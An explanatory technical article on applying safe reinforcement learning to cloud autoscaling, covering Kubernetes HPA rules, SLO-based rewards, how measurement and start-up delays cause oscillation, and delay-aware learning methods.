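# Safe reinforcement learning for autoscaling production systems

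## What an autoscaler does and how reinforcement learning fits in

An autoscaler is a controller that automatically adjusts a cloud service's computing capacity as demand changes. Most autoscalers in production follow simple rules that engineers have tuned by hand, adding capacity when the processors are busier than a chosen level and removing it when they are less busy. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to replace these rules with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a controller improves by measuring the results of its own decisions. The appeal is that such a controller adapts itself to each service, but it also acts on a system people are using, so its mistakes can affect them. Some of its early decisions will be bad, its measurements are out of date, and the capacity it orders takes seconds or minutes to arrive. Safe reinforcement learning consists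 of methods for limiting the resulting damage.

### Services, replicas and targets

A cloud service is a program, or a group of programs, that runs in a data centre and answers requests over a network. Each running copy is called a replica. Replicas share the requests, so ten replicas can carry roughly ten times the traffic of one. Kubernetes is the most widely used system for running services in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. In Kubernetes, a replica is called a pod, and the machines that run pods are called nodes.

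An operator can adjust capacity by changing the number of replicas (horizontal scaling) or the processor or memory limit of each replica (vertical scaling). A program that exceeds its processor limit slows down, and the operating system kills a container that exceeds its memory limit, so people ask for more than they need. *Autopilot* (Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues, 2020) reports that at Google the gap between limit and actual use was 46% for jobs that people managed by hand and 23% for jobs under the company's automatic system.

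Utilisation is the share of its requested resources that a replica is using. A replica that requests two processor cores and keeps one busy has a utilisation of 50%. Low utilisation means paying for idle machines, while very high utilisation leaves no room for a burst of traffic.

Users notice speed and errors, though, not utilisation. Operators set a target for the performance users should get, called a service-level objective (SLO). Missing the target is an SLO violation. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the example that 99% of requests should finish in under 100 milliseconds. The target uses a percentage because an average can hide slow requests. If 95% of requests take 50 milliseconds and the other 5% take a full second, the average is 97.5 milliseconds, which is under 100 even though one request in twenty takes a second. Google also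 advises against requiring a service to meet its SLO all the time, and recommends an "error budget", a rate of misses that the operator will tolerate.

An autoscaler decides how much capacity a service should have, while a scheduler decides which machine runs each piece of work. The Kubernetes scheduler watches for new pods that have no node, rules out nodes without enough room, scores the rest and assigns each pod to the node with the highest score. If an autoscaler raises a service from four replicas to six, the scheduler has to place two new pods. When no node has room, the pods wait and add no capacity. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (Punniyamoorthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in sudden surges, when pod counts rise faster than the cluster can add machines.

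### The standard rule

Kubernetes comes with a rule-based controller of replica counts, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA). It runs every 15 seconds by default. On each pass it averages a measurement, typically processor utilisation, over the service's pods and applies the formula in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the official documentation:

desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × measured utilisation ÷ target utilisation⌉

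The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With four replicas at 90% and a target of 60%, the result is 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6. Four replicas at 90% do 3.6 replicas' worth of work, and spreading that work over six puts each at 60%. If traffic then falls until the six average 35%, the result is 6 × 35 ÷ 60 = 3.5, which rounds up to four.

The HPA does not change the replica count when the measurement is within 10% of the target, so a reading of 63% against a target of 60% has no effect. It also removes capacity more cautiously than it adds it. Before making a cut, it compares its past recommendations over a period called the stabilisation window. If an operator supplies several measurements, the HPA runs the formula on each and uses the largest result.

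All this assumes that adding replicas will divide the work. If requests are slow because a database behind the service is slow, going from four replicas to six won't help, since all six will wait on the same database.

### Why anyone wants a learned controller

Someone has to choose the 60% figure, and the right value depends on how the service behaves near its limit, how fast its traffic rises and how long a new replica takes to start. Qiu, Mao and colleagues built *AWARE*, a framework for running learned autoscalers on Kubernetes, mainly because setting thresholds well takes expert knowledge of each application, and repeating the work for every service in a large system is laborious. Punniyamoorthy and colleagues add that settings tuned for one workload do not carry over well to others.

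A second complaint is that rule-based controllers don't anticipate load. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) says that they "act on the present observation, optimise one step at a time". The HPA adds replicas only after utilisation has risen, a lag that *SLO-Scaler* (2026) puts at 30 to 90 seconds. A controller that had learned how traffic rises each morning could start adding replicas earlier.

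The autoscaler may also use the wrong signal. *FIRM* (Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020), a research system for managing services made of many small cooperating programs, showed latency spiking because programs on the same machine were competing for memory bandwidth. Processor utilisation barely moved, so a processor-based autoscaler did not help. This alone is not a strong argument for learning, since an operator can set the HPA to scale on request latency instead. The results of another FIRM experiment are harder to handle with a single threshold. On a test application receiving 500 requests per second, enlarging the existing container cut latency more than adding another one, whichever resource was short. At 1,500 requests per second, adding containers worked better when the processor was the bottleneck, but enlarging them still worked better when memory was. The best action depended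 on both the load and the scarce resource, and the load at which it changed differed between applications.

None of this proves that reinforcement learning does better in practice. Khilji and colleagues agree that it is worth trying, but point out that production control is still reactive and hand-tuned.

### Reinforcement learning, applied to an autoscaler

Reinforcement learning treats control as a series of steps. At each step the controller observes the service's state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The service then moves to a new state. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

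For an autoscaler, the state is a set of measurements, such as the replica count, the utilisation of each resource, recent latency and the change in traffic. The action might be "go to six replicas" or "raise each replica's memory limit by 5%". The reward is high when the service is fast and the machines are busy. The policy, usually a neural network, is the learned rule that maps each state to an action. The HPA formula is also a policy, but a person wrote it.

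A learned policy can anticipate changes in demand only if its inputs contain signs of them. With current utilisation as its only input, it could respond only to present load, like the HPA, so designers add measures of change. *VERA* (Pramono, Ren and Peng, 2026), a vertical autoscaler for the memory of scientific computing jobs, gives its controller 14 measurements, including the recent slope of memory use and the highest use so far, because a single reading does not show whether demand is rising or falling.

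The controller's policy should maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting matters here because an extra replica costs money immediately but helps only later, when traffic arrives. A reward 60 steps ahead keeps 55% of its weight under AWARE's γ of 0.99, but about 0.2% under FIRM's 0.9. FIRM's steps last one second, so rewards a minute ahead have almost no effect on what its controller learns. That is tolerable for FIRM's main actions, which change the limits of running containers within a step, but would be a poor choice for adding replicas that need a minute to start.

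To learn which actions earn more reward, the controller has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions other than the policy's current best guess. If that guess is six replicas, the controller has to run five at some point to learn whether five would be enough. FIRM and AWARE both explore by adding random noise to the policy's output. Their learning algorithm trains two neural networks, an actor that produces the action and a critic that estimates the discounted reward that will follow. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Exploring on a live service can harm its users, who have to wait if five replicas turn out to be too few.

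### A worked example: the reward in FIRM

Qiu and colleagues built AWARE on FIRM's open-source autoscaler and restated its design in a compact form. The state contains the current processor and memory limits, the utilisation of processor, memory, disk and network, how well the service is meeting its SLO, and the observed change in load. The action sets new processor and memory limits and a number of replicas, so it combines vertical and horizontal scaling. The reward at step t is

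rₜ = α·SPₜ·|R| + (1 − α)·Σ RUᵢ

- SPₜ, "SLO preservation", is the target divided by the measured value. With a target of 100 milliseconds and a measured latency of 125, it is 0.8. It is 1 whenever latency is below the target, so extra speed earns nothing.
- R is the set of resources that count, and |R| is how many there are.
- RUᵢ is the utilisation of resource i, and the sum runs over all the resources in R.
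- α is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the SLO matters relative to utilisation.

Multiplying SPₜ by |R| puts the two halves on the same scale. With two resources, each half is at most 2 before weighting. The table shows three invented cases with processor and memory as the resources, a target of 100 milliseconds and α = 0.5.

| Situation | Latency | SP | Processor | Memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
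| Target met, machines fairly busy | 90 ms | 1 | 60% | 50% | 1.55 |
| Target met, machines mostly idle | 60 ms | 1 | 35% | 30% | 1.325 |
| Target missed by a factor of two | 200 ms | 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 1.35 |

The reward is highest where it should be, but the service that takes twice the permitted time scores slightly better than the one that meets its target with idle machines. Few operators would agree with that ranking. Raising α above roughly 0.51 reverses the order. Engineers therefore still have to tune by hand, choosing α instead of a utilisation threshold, and a poor choice can teach the controller to sacrifice latency for efficiency.

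The original formula in FIRM, by Qiu and colleagues, differs in detail. It counts five resources, including memory bandwidth and processor cache, and divides the use of each by its current limit. Neither version contains a term for how often the controller reverses its decisions, so a policy that adds and removes the same replica all day loses reward only through its effect on latency and utilisation. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which describes an autoscaler for small computing sites close to users, includes a separate stability term in its reward and gives SLO compliance a weight of 0.55.

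Rewards can also have loopholes. Pramono and colleagues set a large penalty for running out of memory, which kills the job, and a steady reward for keeping the memory limit close to actual use. They worked out that a controller could still gain reward overall by lowering the limit until the job crashed, recovering slowly, and then collecting the efficiency reward for a long time. To prevent this, they ended the training run when the job crashed, so that no later reward could offset the penalty.

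### The harms that "safe" refers to

Too little capacity does the most immediate harm. Requests queue, latency passes the SLO and the service begins to drop traffic. For this reason, Google's *Managing Load*, a chapter on handling traffic in production, treats scaling up as more important and less risky than scaling down. The damage from a shortage depends on the workload. A web service that loses one replica to a memory limit keeps running on the others, whereas a scientific job whose parts depend on one another may lose hours of computation.

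Oscillation, also called thrashing or flapping, is the repeated addition and removal of capacity. It wastes money on starting replicas that are soon removed, and it leaves the service short of capacity whenever demand returns just after a cut.

Costs can also grow out of control. In one scenario from Google, a bug in a new release uses processor time without doing useful work, and the autoscaler keeps adding replicas until it exhausts the quota. Under the HPA formula, if every replica stays at 90% utilisation however many there are, a 60% target raises the count from 4 to 6, 9, 14, 21 and 32 on successive recalculations, until it reaches the operator's maximum. FIRM's reward would not reflect the waste either, because useless processor work raises utilisation just as useful work does.

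Some of the damage is to systems that the service shares with others. More replicas send more queries to the same database. If a dependency is failing and requests pile up waiting for it, extra replicas add to its load and can keep it from recovering. One service can also use up a quota that other services need. A controller whose state and reward describe a single service does not measure any of these effects, and FIRM explicitly assumes that machine resources are unlimited.

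Rule-based autoscalers can cause all of these harms. Learning adds another source of harm, because the controller takes some bad actions while exploring or before it knows they are bad.

A reinforcement learning controller can cause harm both during and after training. During training, the policy is poor and exploration is frequent. In AWARE's tests, an untrained controller caused about 56 times as many SLO violations as the standard rules over its first 100 training episodes. Engineers can avoid much of this harm by training the controller away from the live service. After training, the policy is fixed and exploration has stopped, but the policy may fail when conditions change, such as when there is a new software release, larger files, or a different traffic pattern. In the same study, moving a trained policy to a different application cut its reward by 46% on average. Training away from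 the live service does not remove this risk, because the new conditions may not have existed during training. If the controller retrains on the live service to adapt, it exposes real users to exploration again.

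## Where the delays come from and how they cause oscillation

Two kinds of delay affect an autoscaler, whether it is a learned policy or the HPA. The observation delay is the time between a change in the service and the controller detecting it. The action delay is the time between a scaling decision and the new capacity serving requests. Each consists of several smaller delays.

### From a change in load to a decision

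When traffic to a Kubernetes service rises, its CPU usage rises within moments, but the HPA does not read that usage directly. According to Kubernetes' *Resource metrics pipeline*, an agent on each node measures the containers there, Metrics Server collects the measurements from all the nodes, and the HPA fetches them through the cluster's central server.

Metrics Server collects readings at fixed intervals of at least 10 seconds. In *How quickly can the Kubernetes HPA scale your app?*, Sivko (2022) gradually raised the traffic to a small image-resizing service. After processor use passed the target, the HPA took 2 minutes 5 seconds to react with the then-default 60-second interval and 30 seconds with a 10-second interval. Shorter intervals also catch more brief changes in load. In *How to shorten the collecting interval(resolution) ?*, Alex, a Metrics Server user, worried that even 15-second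 readings would miss the peaks of a fast-changing load.

Cloud providers' own autoscalers can wait longer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes measurements of its virtual machines every five minutes by default, or every minute if the customer turns on detailed monitoring, according to AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025). Customers can also publish more frequent measurements themselves. In *Faster scaling with Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling Target Tracking*, Choudhury and Souza ran the same load test with 60-second and 10-second measurements. With 60-second measurements, the processors spent three minutes above the 60% utilisation target and reached 100% before capacity grew. With 10-second measurements, capacity grew after one minute and utilisation stayed closer to the target.

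Averaging adds to the lag. Kubernetes measures processor utilisation as a mean over a period set by the node's agent. If utilisation jumps from 70% to 100%, a 60-second average is still only 80% twenty seconds later. Engineers accept this because raw load is noisy. Dehigama, Jesalpura and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Strict SLOs with Low Cost under Fine-Grained Load Fluctuations*, analysed an hour of Twitter traffic. The load stayed within 7.2% of its mean when averaged over a minute, but varied by as much as 50% from second to second. A controller that reacted to the per-second load would keep reversing its scaling decisions, while one that uses the one-minute average misses bursts long enough to delay requests.

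A finished reading then waits up to 15 seconds for the controller's next pass under the HPA's default setting. In *Why Is It Not Solved Yet?*, Straesser, Grohmann and colleagues (2022) copied an industrial partner's production setup, collecting measurements and making decisions every 30 seconds.

### From a decision to a served request

A new replica can start immediately if a node has room for it. Otherwise a separate program, the cluster autoscaler, has to request another machine. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE cluster autoscaling*, it adds machines when it finds pods that the scheduler could not place, so the wait for a machine begins only after the HPA has acted. In small clusters it may check for such pods every few seconds. In their scalability tests, the Kubernetes developers aimed for at most 20 seconds between the scheduler failing to place a pod and the request for a machine.

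The rest of the delay depends on the cloud provider. According to Dehigama and colleagues, a new virtual machine often takes a minute or more to start. Zou, Lu and colleagues assumed five minutes per machine in their *OptScaler* simulations for the payments company Ant Group. If the customer's quota has run out, the pods wait until resources become available.

The program inside the replica also takes time to start. The Java services that Straesser and colleagues tested took about 35 seconds on average to become ready. *GKE under the hood* (Kłobuszewski and Arcea, 2024) timed the whole process on Google's managed Kubernetes service. Ten replicas that needed graphics processors (GPUs) were ready after 2 minutes 9 seconds, and a deployment of 5,000 ordinary replicas was ready after 3 minutes 30 seconds.

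Replicas that serve large language models take much longer to start than ordinary web services. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) puts their start-up time at two to ten minutes, compared with seconds for a simple web pod. Each replica has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which take up 14 to 140 gigabytes for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion.

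Loading the weights is only part of the startup delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) also lists starting the serving software, compiling code, measuring memory use and recording the sequence of GPU operations, all before the first word comes out. Its system keeps weights and compiled code in memory shared by two servers, which a GPU can read at about 22 gigabytes a second. At that speed, 14 gigabytes would take less than a second, so the other stages would account for most of the delay. *PhOSv1* (2026) points out that requests wait in a queue until the new servers are ready, so slow starts directly cause SLO violations.

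A replica may not perform normally just after it starts, because it may still be filling caches or compiling code at runtime. Its processor use can spike before it handles much traffic, and if the autoscaler includes that spike in its average, it may add more replicas. AWS's *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group* therefore recommends leaving new machines out of the average for a set time, and suggests starting with 300 seconds if the customer doesn't know how long the machines need. This warmup setting is off by default.

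### A jump from 700 to 1,400 requests a second

For example, a service might have ten replicas that can each handle 100 requests a second, and a utilisation target of 70%. At 700 requests a second, it is on target. Load then jumps to 1,400 requests a second. Measurements arrive 30 seconds late, the controller decides every 15 seconds, and a new replica takes 90 seconds to start.

In the worst case, the first high reading arrives just after a decision, so the controller first orders new replicas 45 seconds after the jump, and they start serving requests at 135 seconds. Until then, 400 more requests arrive each second than the service can answer. If none time out, 54,000 requests (400 × 135) are waiting when the new replicas start. Even with five extra replicas running, a request that joins the back of the queue then waits 36 seconds.

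The first scale-up order is also too small. Serving 1,400 requests a second at 70% utilisation takes 20 replicas, but a replica whose CPU limit equals its CPU request cannot exceed 100% utilisation. The 10 existing replicas therefore show the same utilisation at 1,400 requests a second as at 1,000 or 5,000, and the HPA formula gives ⌈10 × 100 ÷ 70⌉ = 15. Scaling on requests per replica avoids this ceiling, because each replica is receiving 140 a second against a target of 70, which gives 10 × 140 ÷ 70 = 20. AWS offers this metric, but it is a good guide only when requests need similar amounts of work, which requests to language models do not.

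Between 45 and 135 seconds, the controller makes several more decisions while the reading stays at 100%. Its requests depend on how it treats the replicas that have not started.

| Seconds after the jump | Replicas working | Total ordered, if unstarted replicas count as working | Total ordered, if unstarted replicas count as idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| 75 | 10 | 32 | 15 |
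| 90 | 10 | 46 | 15 |
| 105 | 10 | 66 | 15 |
| 120 | 10 | 95 | 15 |

The controller orders too many replicas because it multiplies the number it has ordered by a reading from only those already running. At 60 seconds it has ordered 15 replicas but only ten are running, and it calculates as if all 15 were overloaded. It corrects the same shortage again at every pass, and by the time the first new replicas start, it has ordered almost five times as many as the service needs.

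The same mistake can happen in reverse. Suppose all 95 replicas are running and the queue has cleared. They are 14.7% busy, and the formula correctly gives 20. If the controller removes the other 75 at once, its next reading, 15 seconds later, still describes the period when there were 95. The controller applies that 14.7% to 20 replicas and gets ⌈20 × 14.7 ÷ 70⌉ = 5. Five replicas can answer only 500 of the 1,400 requests arriving each second, so a new queue forms and the controller starts ordering replicas again. Load has been constant since the original jump, so the delay alone causes the oscillation.

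### How production rules limit the damage

The last column of the table follows the HPA's treatment of replicas that are not ready. When the HPA is about to add replicas based on CPU use, it counts the unready ones as using 0%. With ten replicas at 100% and five unready ones at 0%, the average is 66.7%, which is close enough to the target that the HPA adds no more. AWS also counts machines that are warming up as part of the capacity it has already requested, and it removes no machines until the warm-up finishes.

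The drawback is slow correction when the first order was too small. The queue keeps all 15 replicas fully busy, but the controller has to wait for readings from the new ones before it orders more. The next order, for 22, takes effect 270 seconds after the jump, and the queue lasts more than five minutes. If the first order had been for 20, the queue would have cleared after 225 seconds.

These rules also depend on a good estimate of the start-up time. Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* warns that if the operator sets this period much too long, the autoscaler may ignore valid readings and underestimate the size it needs. In Kubernetes, the HPA may disregard a new pod's CPU readings for the first five minutes by default. Operators can change this period only for a whole cluster, so a web service that starts in seconds gets the same setting as a language model that takes ten minutes.

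The HPA's 10% tolerance band keeps it from reacting to small fluctuations but makes it less precise. The default suits most uses but is too coarse for some (Kubernetes, 2025). A service with 1,000 replicas can have about 100 too many or too few before the HPA acts. Recent versions of Kubernetes let operators set different tolerances for each service, and for scaling up and scaling down.

The stabilisation window would have prevented the cut from 20 replicas to five. Before removing replicas, the HPA takes the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes. It would keep all 95 replicas for five minutes, then cut to 20. The mistaken recommendation of five would have no effect because the window would still contain recommendations of 20, and accurate readings would arrive before those expired. This works only if the window is longer than the observation delay. Google Cloud uses ten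 minutes by default and allows up to an hour.

A window of this kind prolongs bad scaling decisions as well as good ones. Keeping 75 unnecessary replicas for five minutes wastes more than six replica-hours, and a single false peak has the same effect as a real one. The window is therefore a poor substitute for counting unstarted replicas properly.

Rate limits restrict how many replicas the controller can add or remove in a given time. The HPA's default limit on growth is loose, allowing it to double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more, every 15 seconds. This would not have slowed the runaway orders in the example, because a reading of 100% against a 70% target can multiply the count by only 1.43 at a time. The industrial partner of Straesser and colleagues used much tighter limits, adding at most five replicas a minute and removing at most two every five minutes. Under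 those limits, the same faulty rule would have reached only 20 replicas by 105 seconds. But a service that really needed to go from ten replicas to 60 would spend nine minutes placing the orders, and going from 95 back to 20 would take more than three hours.

Limits on removing replicas are most useful when new ones start slowly. By default, the HPA can remove every replica above the operator's minimum in one step once the stabilisation window allows it. Google Cloud lets operators cap the reduction from a recent peak. In its example, a group that peaked at 70 machines in the past half hour can lose no more than 20, so at least 50 remain to handle a second surge while new ones start.

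Together these settings make autoscalers grow quickly and shrink slowly. By default, the HPA has no stabilisation window for growth. When an AWS customer sets several targets, the AWS autoscaler adds machines if any one target requires more, and removes them only if all the targets can be met with fewer. As a result, a service whose load rises briefly every few minutes may never shrink.

None of this makes the first new replica arrive sooner. Only spare capacity or a forecast can cover the first 135 seconds. With a 50% target, the example service would have been running 14 replicas before the jump and could have answered all 1,400 requests without a queue, but its operator would have paid for 40% more replicas at all other times. Dehigama and colleagues measured a milder version of this tradeoff in a ten-minute test of the HPA. Tuning it for the SLO instead of for cost raised average use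 from 12.1 to 14 virtual machines and increased the cost by about 9%, but cut the share of requests that missed the SLO from 3.5% to 0.29%.

### Missing and wrong measurements

The controller can estimate the present state from a late reading if it knows the reading's age and what scaling it has ordered since, because the reading was correct when the agent took it. A missing reading gives it no information, and a wrong one can lead it to scale in the wrong direction for as long as the fault lasts.

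These faults are most common when the service is overloaded. In tests by Straesser and colleagues, collecting measurements from a replica took from 0.2 to 10 seconds, and the long times occurred mainly under overload. Some overloaded replicas returned no valid measurements, and processor use sometimes read zero.

The HPA handles missing readings cautiously. It treats replicas without readings as using nothing when it is about to add capacity, and as exactly at the target when it is about to remove some. This prevents large mistakes but can also prevent necessary scaling. In the example, if two of the ten overloaded replicas fail to report, the average becomes 80% and the HPA scales to 12 replicas instead of 15. If three fail to report, the average is 70% and it adds none. When data points are missing, AWS's autoscaler stops scaling until new ones arrive. Straesser and colleagues had one of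 their autoscalers switch to processor use when the application's own measurements had been missing for a minute or more.

A wrong reading does not trigger any of these rules, because it looks like a valid one. If a reporting fault makes a request count fall to zero, an autoscaler will treat it as an absence of traffic. Overloaded replicas in the same tests sometimes returned errors faster than they could have returned real answers. A controller that scaled on response time could have mistaken these fast errors for good performance, and so could a learned controller with FIRM's reward, if its latency figure included failed requests.

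Accurate readings can mislead an autoscaler in a similar way when services depend on each other. Every request in Straesser and colleagues' test application passed through a gateway. When the gateway was overloaded, it forwarded fewer requests, so the services behind it became less busy and the autoscaler sometimes removed their replicas. Once the gateway recovered, the full load reached services that now had too little capacity. A stabilisation window prevents this only if it is longer than the dip in load, so the HPA's default of five minutes would be too short for a gateway that stays overloaded for ten. Language-model servers have a related problem, since the memory that holds the text of current requests can fill up while the processor is idle.

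## Learning a policy when observations and actions are late

A learned policy can make the same mistake as the faulty rule in the earlier example, which ordered too many replicas because it ignored the ones that had not started. Delay breaks the Markov assumption behind reinforcement learning, because the latest measurements and the current action no longer determine what is likely to happen next. In the example, the controller reads ten working replicas at 100% utilisation both 45 and 120 seconds after the jump in load. At 45 seconds it has ordered nothing, but by 120 seconds 56 more replicas are on the way. A policy that receives only those readings has to choose the same action both times, although the service will behave very differently after each.

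The last action sent has become an unobserved part of the current state, in the terms of *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020). *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) shows the effect in a W-shaped maze, which an agent escapes by moving up from the middle branch. Agents that ignored the delay tended to go back and forth between the outer branches, much as a delayed autoscaler alternates between too many replicas and too few. At longer delays, even the best of them did worse than an agent moving at random.

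### Adding past actions to the state

The standard repair is to add the missing actions to the state. If measurements are Δ steps old at time t, the augmented state is

x(t) = (s(t − Δ), a(t − Δ), …, a(t − 1))

The augmented state is the last observed state followed by every action taken since. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) proved in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* that augmenting the state this way reduces a decision process with delays to one without delays, which differs only in the size of its state space. An ordinary learning algorithm then works on the augmented state without modification.

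The same state works for late actions. Suppose a controller has up-to-date readings at noon, but its orders take two minutes to take effect. When it chooses what happens at 12:02, it knows the state at noon and the orders due to take effect before then. A controller with instant actions and two-minute-old readings has the same information when it acts at 12:02. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) proved in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of delay allow the same best policies, and that they add up when both are present. In the autoscaling example, readings are 30 seconds old, replicas take 90 seconds to start and the controller decides every 15 seconds, so the total delay is 2 + 6 = 8 steps.

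The proof requires a constant delay and actions that take effect in the order the controller chose them. Autoscalers often break both conditions. Removing a replica can take seconds while adding one takes 90, so a removal can take effect before an addition that was ordered earlier. The proof also assumes that the controller can choose the actions that take effect during the first few steps. An autoscaler switched on during a surge can't do this, because nothing it orders will help for the first 90 seconds. When Sintes and colleagues removed this assumption in a small grid world with an action delay of three steps, the average final score fell from −1 to −4, one point for each step the agent waited.

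Augmentation takes a lot of data and computation because the number of possible action histories grows exponentially with the delay. A controller that can add or remove up to two replicas, or do nothing, has five actions, so a total delay of eight steps gives 5⁸ = 390,625 histories for each observation. At one decision every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day, the controller would need at least 68 days to go through them all once. Walsh and colleagues proved that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. In their tests, planning with the augmented state became infeasible beyond a delay of five steps.

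Neural networks don't need to visit every history, because they generalise from similar ones. An autoscaler's designer can also discard most of the detail in each history. Eight actions of between −2 and +2 replicas can add up to only 33 different totals, from −16 to +16, so recording just the number of pending replicas would replace 390,625 histories with 33 values. However, it would not show whether those replicas will start in 15 seconds or 90. Recording how many replicas are due at each future step keeps the timing and still merges many histories. This is a compact form of the action buffer in *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020), which holds the actions that have yet to take effect. The HPA does something similar but cruder when it counts unready replicas as idle.

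A policy cannot use information that has not arrived, however the state is defined. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) constructs a case in which a delay of d steps does not reduce the achievable reward, but a delay of d + 1 steps gives every policy a 50% chance of missing the best action. Similarly, if a service's traffic always doubled two minutes after the first sign of a surge, a total delay of two minutes would be harmless. With a three-minute delay, any policy without spare capacity would leave the service short for at least a minute.

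### Predicting the present state

An approach that takes less computation is to estimate the current state and give that to an ordinary policy. The method of Walsh and colleagues starts from the last observation and uses a model of the system to predict the most likely result of each later action in turn. It then chooses the action that would be best in the predicted state if there were no delay. For an autoscaler, the model would add the replicas that have started since the last reading, estimate how many requests have arrived and update the queue. To allow for start-up time, it would then continue simulating until a new replica could begin work.

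This assumes that the most likely outcome nearly always happens. If the probability of any other outcome is at most δ, the method's error in estimating the value of a policy is at most γδR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in AWARE, and δ = 1%, the bound is 99R, which is almost worthless because no policy can earn more than 100R in total. The bound is pessimistic, though. In a version of the maze where moves went in the intended direction only 70% of the time, the method still did about as well as planning with the full augmented state.

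Traffic is the uncertain part of autoscaling. A model can predict the effect of adding ten replicas fairly well, but the controller's past actions are little help in predicting how many requests will arrive in the next two minutes.

Belief-based methods estimate the probability of each possible present state. Most of them predict one step at a time, so each error feeds into the next prediction. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) bounds the accumulated error by ε(1 − L^Δ)/(1 − L), where ε is the model's error in one step, L is the factor by which each step can multiply an existing error, and Δ is the number of steps predicted. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 11ε after eight steps and 201ε after 32. If L is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 10ε.

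The method proposed in the same paper predicts all the missing states at once with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The paper tests it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the same kind of learner without delay. With a delay of 128 steps, the new method scored 0.41, 0.20 and 0.40 on three simulated robots, while no competing method scored above 0.15 on any of them. With a delay of eight steps, it scored 0.35, 0.77 and 0.99, and the best augmentation-based methods did slightly better on all three. Long delays matter for services that start slowly. A language model that takes ten minutes to start has an action delay of 40 steps if the controller decides every 15 seconds.

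The predictor also needs good data before the controller starts learning. At a delay of 32 steps, a predictor trained in advance on recorded data without delays scored between 0.42 and 0.68, while one trained from scratch alongside the policy scored about 0.1. Operators can build such a dataset from logs by using timestamps to match each action with the service's state when the action took effect.

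*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) makes more use of this hindsight. Its method realigns past data to train one policy as if there were no delay. It then trains the real policy, which receives only the augmented state, to match the first. The table gives average scores over a million training steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. An algorithm from the same family scored 8,608 without delay.

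| Method | Delay of 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Predict the present step by step | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Learn directly on the augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Augmented state for the actor, ordinary state for the critic | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Match a policy trained on realigned data | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

The fourth method, BPQL, works because only the actor has to select actions in real time. The critic, which estimates future reward, can use measurements that arrive later. With a delay of 20 steps, BPQL scored about 37 times as much as learning directly on the augmented state, but less than half the score without delay. Another recent method, VDPO, scored higher than BPQL on two of the six tasks at delays of five and ten steps.

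Lee and colleagues' justification for the practical version of their method is exact only when the system is deterministic. To test it with randomness, they added noise to the simulated robots' actions at a delay of ten steps. Noise of 10% of the largest action lowered the HalfCheetah score by 35%. An autoscaler faces a different kind of randomness, because traffic can change suddenly whatever the controller does. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) argues that learned schedulers must allow for late monitoring signals and warm-up time. Most tests of methods that handle such delays use simulated robots, so the results are better evidence of which methods cope with long delays than of how much any of them would help a cloud service.

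### Using recent measurements as memory

A recurrent neural network can handle delay without a separate model of the system. It processes measurements in sequence and carries information forward from one to the next, so it can learn which past readings matter. The designer doesn't have to specify the delay, but the network needs a history that spans it and includes past actions or their visible effects.

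*Learning to Remember* tested this approach on two real Kubernetes clusters with recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure Functions service. Its policy receives the eight most recent observations, each with 13 values, including the replica count, latency and request rate. Two recurrent layers process the observations, and an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most informative ones. Average latency stayed within the 50-millisecond target for 98.8% of the run, compared with 49.6% for a policy with a single recurrent layer and 43.5% for the HPA with fixed settings. KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on that scales on events and external measurements, matched the new policy's latency but used about four times as much replica time.

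These results provide little evidence about long start-up delays. The paper reports a container start-up time of about a quarter of a second, and it notes that the policy's replica count still follows the load instead of rising ahead of it. The policy's memory also holds only eight readings, which would cover two minutes at one reading every 15 seconds. A policy for a language model that takes ten minutes to start would need at least 40 readings to cover all the scaling actions still pending.

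### When the delay varies

Most of these methods assume a fixed delay, and some fail badly when the delay varies. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* reports that BPQL scored 0.87 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, when every observation was eight steps late, but only 0.20 when the delay varied randomly between one and eight steps, even though the average delay was shorter. The method that forecasts directly scored 0.86 under the same random delays.

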